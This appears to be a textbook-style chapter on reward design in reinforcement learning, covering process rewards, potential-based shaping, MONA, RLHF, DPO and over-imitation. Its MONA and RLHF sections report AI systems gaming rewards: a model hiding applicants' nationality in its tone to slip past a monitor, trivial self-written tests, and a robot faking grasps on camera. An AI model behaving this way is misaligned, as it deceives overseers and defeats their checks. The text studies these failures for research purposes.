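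Since 2023, much of the research on process supervision has looked for ways to label steps without human annotators. *LeanPRM* (2026) compares sources of these labels. Math-Shepherd samples many continuations from a step and scores the step by how often they reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Agents outside mathematics usually have no such checker, so researchers estimate an action's value from the attempt's final outcome.

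Training against learned step scores remains difficult. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that gradually came to give empty or one-step answers. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising after the agent's success rate had begun to fall.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a compromise that gives the answer checker priority. If the checker passes some answers in a group and fails others, training uses only the checker's verdicts as rewards. The method uses a process reward model only if the checker fails every answer. Each token then gets credit based on the step scores, relative to the group average, much as in *DeepSeekMath*. The method raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger.

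Comparing answers within a group prevents one kind of exploit. If a stylistic habit raises the scores of all answers to a problem equally, it also raises the average, so no answer gains an advantage. A habit that raises some answers' scores more than others can still be rewarded. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but poorly on the harder collection, where groups of failed answers are most common. The process reward model therefore takes over most often on the kind of problem where it is least reliable.

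### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer may want faster learning without changing what counts as success. Extra rewards can easily change it, as the corridor robot shows. Suppose it starts three squares from the door and earns 5 for arriving, which ends the attempt. There is no time limit, and γ is 0.95. To help it along, the designer adds 1 for every step closer and charges nothing for stepping back. Going straight to the door then earns

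1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × (1 + 5) = 7.37.

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) = 10.26.

The robot does better by never arriving. To make going straight the best policy, the designer would have to raise the arrival reward above 8.7, or to nearly 49 if γ were 0.99.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without this risk. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

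γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts it. The sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero in the state that ends the attempt. If the run never ends, bounded potentials are enough, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero.

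The agent's behaviour cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This does not change how the policies rank, so the best policy remains the best.

For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of squares to the door. The three forward steps now earn extra rewards of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00. Stepping back from two squares away to three brings a penalty of 0.85.

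| Reward | Straight to the door | Pacing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 4.51 | 0 |
| Arrival, plus 1 for each step closer | 7.37 | 10.26 |
| Arrival, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 7.51 | 3.00 |

Both returns in the bottom row are 3 higher than with the arrival reward alone, because −Φ(s₀) is 3. A robot that stood still for ever would also receive a discounted total of 3.00, from a reward of 0.15 per step. If a time limit stops the robot after T steps, d squares from the door, the return includes an extra −γᵀd unless the designer sets the potential to zero at that moment.

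Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state, but lacks this form, will change which policy is best in some environment. Rewards that do have this form don't necessarily speed up learning, however. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the exit of a maze, the extra reward will draw the agent into every dead end that leads toward the exit, and it may take a long time to learn its way out.

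The theorem also implies that the extras can't fix a flaw in the original reward. If throwing something at the door's sensor trips it and earns the 5 sooner than walking does, then throwing is the best policy with or without the extras.

### A dense reward made from past successes

Choosing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, avoid this by deriving the step reward from outcomes. They sort the agent's past attempts into successes and failures. For a given action in a given state at a given time step, let w⁺ be the share of successes that include it and w⁻ the share of failures that do. The reward is

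r = outcome reward + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻)),

where λ is a weight and clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. If a move appears in 40% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is 1.39. With λ at 0.05, the value for their simulated kitchen tasks, the move earns about 0.07. A move that appears in no success earns the minimum, −λβ.

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. The result holds for any collection of past attempts, but it assumes that an action in a given state always has the same effect. The proof uses the fact that no successful attempt can have passed through a state from which success is impossible, so an agent that reaches such a state loses λβ on every remaining step. On a path that still leads to success, the agent loses at most λβ per step and also collects 1 for succeeding, so giving up the chance of success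 never increases its total reward.

This guarantee is narrower than that of Ng and colleagues, which preserves the order of all policies and also holds in environments with chance. With chance involved, a reckless move that once happened to work can look like progress. The theorem also uses exact counts, but a robot's camera hardly ever records the same image twice. So in practice a classifier learns to tell moves in successful attempts from moves in failed ones, and its output is used in place of w⁺/w⁻, though the theorem does not account for the classifier's errors.

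The method still worked well on robots. Tsao and colleagues trained a real arm to put a piece of corn into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, with a person signalling each success. The arm exceeded 80% success on all three tasks, while training on the outcome reward alone failed to improve it on the first two. In simulation, the method brought a general-purpose robot model to 90% success in about half as many steps as the outcome reward did. But when training began from scratch with 200 human demonstrations, the method lost its advantage over older ones, and an established imitation method that ignores the outcome reward did equally well.

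The method depends on an accurate success signal. If an attempt passes the check without succeeding, the method counts it as a success and starts to credit each move in it.

### Approving only the steps an overseer understands

Potential-based shaping and success visitation matching aim to reach the same result sooner. The safety argument for process supervision is that the agent should sometimes learn different behaviour. Lightman and colleagues consider it inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than using the outcome as a stand-in for good behaviour.

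Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on a user's total satisfaction over many conversations. It can raise its score by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action by itself, the nudge may still change the user's tastes, but the higher ratings that follow are not credited to the nudge, so they give the assistant no incentive to do it.

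Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + expected discounted reward from all later steps.

MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

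The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns each step because that step looked useful to the overseer. A step that helps only in a plan the overseer can't follow earns no approval and gets no credit for the reward the plan would eventually bring, even if the overseer doesn't detect that anything is wrong.

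Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action, for example by making the action look better than it is.

They tested the method in three environments designed to reward exploits that take more than one step. Two of these used a Gemini language model and had two steps each. In those two, both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

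In the coding environment, the model wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same output, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned high reward but did poorly on hidden, thorough tests. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests.

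In the loan environment, the model summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It wrote approvingly of a Welsh applicant's finances but described the same figures as a cause for concern for an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and swapping it made no difference.

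An accident in the experiments suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. In one run the experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for good loan decisions created the pressure to encode it.

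The last environment was a small grid in which the agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. The attempt ended when a camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed a block in front of the camera and then scored twice, but the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. As they added more, the agent had to take more future steps into account to solve the task at all, which made the camera trick more likely. Even with large errors, they found a planning horizon at which the agent did the task properly.

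The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hidden code reappeared because summaries that secretly passed information to the frozen copy received higher approval. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step seems good in advance, not how it turned out.

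This rules out much of what researchers have developed since 2023 to make step rewards easier to produce. Math-Shepherd bases a step's reward on where its continuations lead, and success visitation matching bases a move's reward on the attempts it appeared in. Both can speed up learning, but neither gives the protection that MONA is meant to provide, because an agent trained with either is still rewarded for steps whose purpose no overseer understands, as long as they lead to a high score.

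The problem can return even when an overseer only makes predictions, if the overseer relies on a cleverer forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market that estimates how useful each loan summary will be. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid the summary up. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the market rated it highly.

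MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the coding environment, a model could skip the trivial tests and write a program that lists the expected outputs. A chat assistant can flatter its user within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are usually easier to detect if designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

An agent that ignores later rewards will almost always collect less of them. It also gives up plans the overseer can't understand, both good and bad. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. In Go, giving up such moves would have no benefit,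 since winning is exactly what the players want. But when a task's measure of success is flawed, the overseer cannot tell whether a baffling move that scores well is brilliant or an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring over MONA for the systems of early 2025. They would use MONA when a developer cannot accept even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

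## The case for learning from human comparisons

People watching a simulated robot can tell a clean backflip from a clumsy one, even if they could not steer the robot through a backflip or write a reward function for one. Supporters of preference feedback want to use that ability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) aimed to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. A person can hardly demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, and it is unclear how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

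In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) developed the idea into a research programme for making agents act as their users intend. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compare this difference in difficulty to the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick. They admit that evaluating the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than producing it, unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

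If those assumptions hold, the agent can find methods that nobody could have shown it, and nobody has to write a reward formula. The reinforcement learning algorithm works out which of the agent's many actions led to a good result, so the user doesn't have to. Since people keep judging the agent while it learns, they can notice when it exploits a mistake in the reward and correct the reward.

### From judgments to a reward

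The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The agent acts, and software selects pairs of short clips of its behaviour, or pairs of answers if the agent is a language model. A person judges which of each pair is better. Supervised learning then fits a reward model to the judgments collected so far, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get higher scores from that model. As the agent's behaviour changes, the software selects new pairs and the cycle repeats.

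To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into predicted choices:

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's scores for the two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip. If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −log P, for the choice the person made. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games in much the same way.

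People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward model.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They blanked out the score display in the games. They also let attempts continue after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have revealed to the agent that falling mattered.

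Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. The agents learned from 700 human comparisons on each robotics task and 5,500 on each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the published abstract.

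On the robotics tasks, the agents performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the game's score with the same kind of algorithm, because random exploration seldom gets past a car and people gave credit for progress towards passing one. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human judgments never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even error-free labels from a program never produced an agent as good as one trained on the true reward.

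The experimenters could already state the goals of these tasks, and did so in their instructions to the contractors. In one robot task, they told contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The benchmark results therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words.

The backflip is better evidence that comparisons can replace a formula. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to flip, land upright and repeat. Meanwhile, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. They used comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg and an Enduro car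 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and could judge the results only from videos.

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward model. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels in this test came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so human error did not cause the failure. It happened because the agent moved on to situations that no comparison covered. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and if it overestimates the reward, the agent has an incentive to learn the wrong behaviour.

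A cloned policy has a similar problem when it leaves the states its demonstrator visited, and DAgger addresses that problem much as collecting fresh comparisons does here. But a clone reaches unfamiliar states by accident, while reinforcement learning steers an agent towards whatever the reward model overrates.

New comparisons don't help if the judge can't see the fault. OpenAI describes training a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so in the video it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

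### What a comparison leaves out

A judge comparing outputs can respond to qualities that nobody thought to list, but the choice alone does not reveal which quality decided the comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy, but did not mention copying.

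After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. They may have been rewarding accuracy, since 29 of 30 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. They may also have been looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, and the labels are consistent with either.

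A comparison also doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the difference from how consistently people choose, and this inference can be wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine a judge who always values action A at 1. The judge values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merit and values it at 0 in the other 60%. The judge therefore values B at 4 on average, yet prefers A in 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward model would score A about 0.41 higher than B, and the agent would learn to choose A.

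Scores would show how much better one option is than another, but people find it hard to give them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up because good labellers used the scale differently from one another and their ratings drifted as the model's samples changed. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

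Judges can use comparisons to guide how an agent does a task by favouring a particular way of doing it. Contractors comparing clips of a simulated robot called Ant had instructions to prefer those in which it stood upright, and Ant learned more from their comparisons than from the program's error-free labels.

Sparse judgments also don't fully determine the step-by-step scores a reward model derives from them. Adding the same amount to every attempt's total changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out. Adding the same amount to every *step* also leaves the predicted choices unchanged if the clips are equally long, but it can change the best policy when attempts differ in length. For the corridor robot that earns 5 for reaching the door, with γ at 0.95 and no time limit,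 adding 0.3 to every step makes going straight to the door worth 5.37 and pacing for ever worth 6.00. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing attempts of varying length.

### Staying close to a reference model

An agent can most easily exploit a reward model by behaving in ways that the comparisons did not cover. Developers of language models therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues trained on

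R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23. The average of the log term over the answers the model now gives is called the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The reward model's score usually comes once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread across its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

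The policy that maximises this penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The share rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and to over 99.99% with β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in score is therefore enough to make the policy give one answer almost every time, even if that difference comes from an error in the reward model.

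The penalty can also supply part of the goal. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a story cheerfully or vividly, the labellers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily!"

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. Some recent large-scale training runs omit the penalty, including reasoning runs that use rule-based rewards. Some developers keep it but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, doing this k times has the same effect as dividing β by k. But in experiments reported in *Gradient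 Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same penalised objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

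r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would be very expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two answers' rewards. The language model's own probabilities then predict the judge's choice, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

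where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, the model and the reference policy are identical, so the predicted chance of the judge's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the prediction rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. The pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence on each update.

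Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO.

DPO still has a proxy reward, the ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference policy's, and it can pick up the same mistakes from the comparisons. The basic method also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so new comparisons can't correct the agent as it changes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which learning from the current model's own answers often gave better results. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online versions of DPO can reveal ranking errors that fixed pairs hide, but only among answers the model produces.

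DPO may also not be equivalent to the two-stage method for real networks, which cannot represent every possible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proposes a modified DPO for this reason. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the two methods perform differently depending on how the models are misspecified.

### Three meanings of "safer"

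People who call preference feedback safer may mean that it leads to fewer mistakes in stating the goal, that it makes mistakes easier to correct, or that it gives the agent less to exploit. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The case is strongest for *fewer mistakes in stating the goal*, at least compared with a hand-written formula. Casper and colleagues list this among the advantages of learning from human comparisons and say the method can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written proxies. The backflip example supports this. But someone still has to tell the judges what to look for, and the summarisation experiment shows that these instructions can leave something out, just as a formula can.

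*Easier correction* depends on fresh comparisons, whose value varies by task. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred summaries from a model trained with continual feedback roughly two-thirds of the time, but this feedback made no difference for the simpler style tasks. It also complicated the software and made poor labelling harder to catch in time, so they recommended collecting comparisons in batches. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), new rounds of comparisons reduced the agent's exploitation of the reward model, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some exploitation remained.

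Correcting the reward model also requires the agent to keep producing alternatives. If the model overrates some habit, the agent adopts it increasingly often, until judges see only pairs in which both answers have it. Casper and colleagues warn that comparisons can then do little to correct the error. Ordinary comparisons also cannot prevent an outcome that would be unacceptable even once, because judges react to behaviour that has already occurred. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking people about hypothetical situations, but acknowledge that realistic ones may be hard to generate.

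A programming error at OpenAI shows how correction can fail even when people are rating a model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

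The claim that human comparisons leave the agent less to exploit is the weakest of the three, because a reward model is still a proxy. An engineer can read a hand-written reward term by term, but a neural network's errors are hard to list in advance. The agent can also gain by misleading the judges, as the grasping robot did. Leike and colleagues, who favour the approach, say that exploitation of the learned reward may be its greatest weakness. They think better reward models could solve the problem in principle, but leave open whether this will work in practice.

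## When agents copy actions that serve no purpose

Demonstrations can include details that don't matter, such as the corridor driver's pause to answer a colleague. A learner that cannot tell which details matter will copy the pause along with the route. Psychologists have tested apes and children on the same problem, and their results provide a standard for judging machines.

### The puzzle box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front, put the stick in and pulled out the food. Only the actions at the front were necessary. The experiment used an opaque box and a transparent one that let the chimpanzees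 see the stick hit the barrier.

Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and put the stick into the useless top hole in a median of 59% of their insertions. When they moved to the transparent box, the median fell to 6%. The other six started with the transparent box and had a median of zero. They mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they were given the opaque box. In separate tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that would miss it or hit a clear barrier. This suggests that they dropped the useless actions because they could see that the stick never reached the food through the top hole.

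Sixteen children, mostly aged three and four, saw the same demonstration with a sticker as the prize. Children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, so the experimenter told these sixteen to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room during each attempt. They still copied the useless actions with both boxes.

Psychologists call copying a demonstrator's actions that do nothing for the goal *over-imitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that studies have found it in adults and across cultures, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out actions they identify as irrelevant. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

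One explanation is that children misunderstand what the extra actions do and copy them automatically. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls this the "causal confusion account". *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* tested it with familiar objects, whose workings the children should have understood. 62% of the children still copied a needless action at least once, and older children copied more. Children who copied an action also rated it as sillier than those who didn't, which is hard to explain if they thought it was useful.

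Another explanation is that children take the extra actions to be a social norm, like clinking glasses before drinking. Horner and Whiten similarly proposed that children are more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. A wish to please someone who is watching may add to the copying but can't fully explain it, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* found over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the demonstrator.

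If the norm account is right, a child who taps the box may know that tapping does not release the sticker. The child can tell the useful actions from the useless ones and copies both, for different reasons. Such a child should also stop copying when there is a good enough reason, and this prediction is useful for testing machines.

### Causal confusion

Even when every demonstrated action has a purpose, a cloned policy can go wrong by tying a useful action to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies that learn from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the policy without the dashboard drives well on the road, because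 the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

An invented example shows why training favours this mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes in ten separate stretches of ten frames, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. On the road, the light starts off and stays off because the policy doesn't brake, so the car never brakes.

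More recordings of the same kind would not expose the error, because the rule would still be 98% accurate. Neither would testing the policy on held-out recordings, since the same driver produced them. The light predicts braking only while someone other than the policy is braking. Behavioural cloning encourages the policy to use any input that predicts the recorded action, so each extra input can add another shortcut.

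The remedy is to change the light independently of the driver. In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 90% of the frames in which the light is on. If an experimenter switched the light on at random moments, the driver would brake in only 10% of them, the usual rate. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes this as

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake),

where "do" means that someone sets the light instead of merely observing it.

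De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the agent's previous action to its input. In Pong, the policy given this information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which some policies received the car's recent positions as input.

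| Policy's input | Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

To find the inputs that matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tested which subset worked best. They did this either by asking an expert what to do in the situations where policies using different subsets disagreed most, or by running the policies and comparing their total rewards. With 30 inputs, as in Pong, there are over a billion subsets, so they estimated the value of each input separately instead of trying every combination.

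Running the policies nearly closed the performance gap on two control tasks within tens of attempts. Querying the expert closed part of the gap with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games. Comparing total rewards did help there, but it requires a reward, and imitation is appealing largely because it doesn't need one. The method also works best when each input represents one separate feature of the situation, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only on distractions they had added themselves.

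Later researchers have mostly fixed particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that infer the previous action from several past frames and repeat it. Because the researchers knew which cue was misleading, they could correct for it without letting the learner act during training. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and conclude that no such fix has been shown to carry over to another case.

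Guo and colleagues train a small network to correct a large robot model, using the moments when an operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the large model's action is also among its inputs, the small network can cancel it exactly, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole action from a few corrections. More data can't remove this shortcut, because it is an exact solution to the training problem. Guo and colleagues therefore removed that input. With two hours of human data, their system raised a real robot's success at plugging a connector into a socket from 10% to 53%.

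Causal confusion also occurs in rewards learned from comparisons, according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

### An agent rewarded for following

Reinforcement learning can produce excessive copying too. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to learn from a demonstrator it met during a task. The agent moved through a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. It earned a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for each wrong one. The order changed between tasks, and with five spheres a random guess had a one in 12 chance of being right. The demonstrator, a scripted expert that knew the order, moved through the same landscape but disappeared for part of the time, so the agent had to remember what it had seen.

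Every order earned the same reward in reverse, so the experimenters could measure how faithfully the agent copied. Across 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

That copying was harmless because both directions earned the same reward. But in one example episode, the expert switched to a wrong order halfway through and the agent kept following. In another, the expert showed a wrong order from the start and then disappeared, and the agent kept to the wrong route even though it lost points for wrong spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues present these as single episodes, which don't show how often agents copy such errors.

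The agent could observe its own rewards, so it could have noticed that the expert was wrong. But the experts in training were nearly perfect, so the agent did well by following them and had no reason to learn to check them against its rewards.

The choice of training tasks also kept the expert useful. In an early experiment with a small, flat landscape, the agent eventually learned to find the right order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. For the final agent, an automatic procedure made tasks harder when the agent was benefiting greatly from the expert and easier when it was benefiting less. This was meant to produce an agent that learns from others, and it did. But it also meant that following the expert earned about as much reward as finding the right order throughout training, and the agent's behaviour with a bad expert is more consistent with having learned to follow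 the expert.

### Language models and a hidden rule

A language model can copy from examples in its prompt without further training. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can pick out which of the behaviours they see matter. They had a small community of agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members, both running OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, followed a hidden norm, such as including a light-bulb emoji in every message or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". A newcomer, running Google's small Gemma-3 4B, did not know the norm. If its latest message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning.

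The newcomer had a good reason to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate. It mostly watched at first and gradually took part more over 50 questions, each debated for three rounds. Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms so that a model could not rely on conventions from its training.

A newcomer that had only a record of past debates largely failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the newcomer was told to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion but was never told that there might be a rule to discover.

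Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft to fit the community. They tried four designs:

- *Direct edit* rewrites the draft to match the patterns in past debates.
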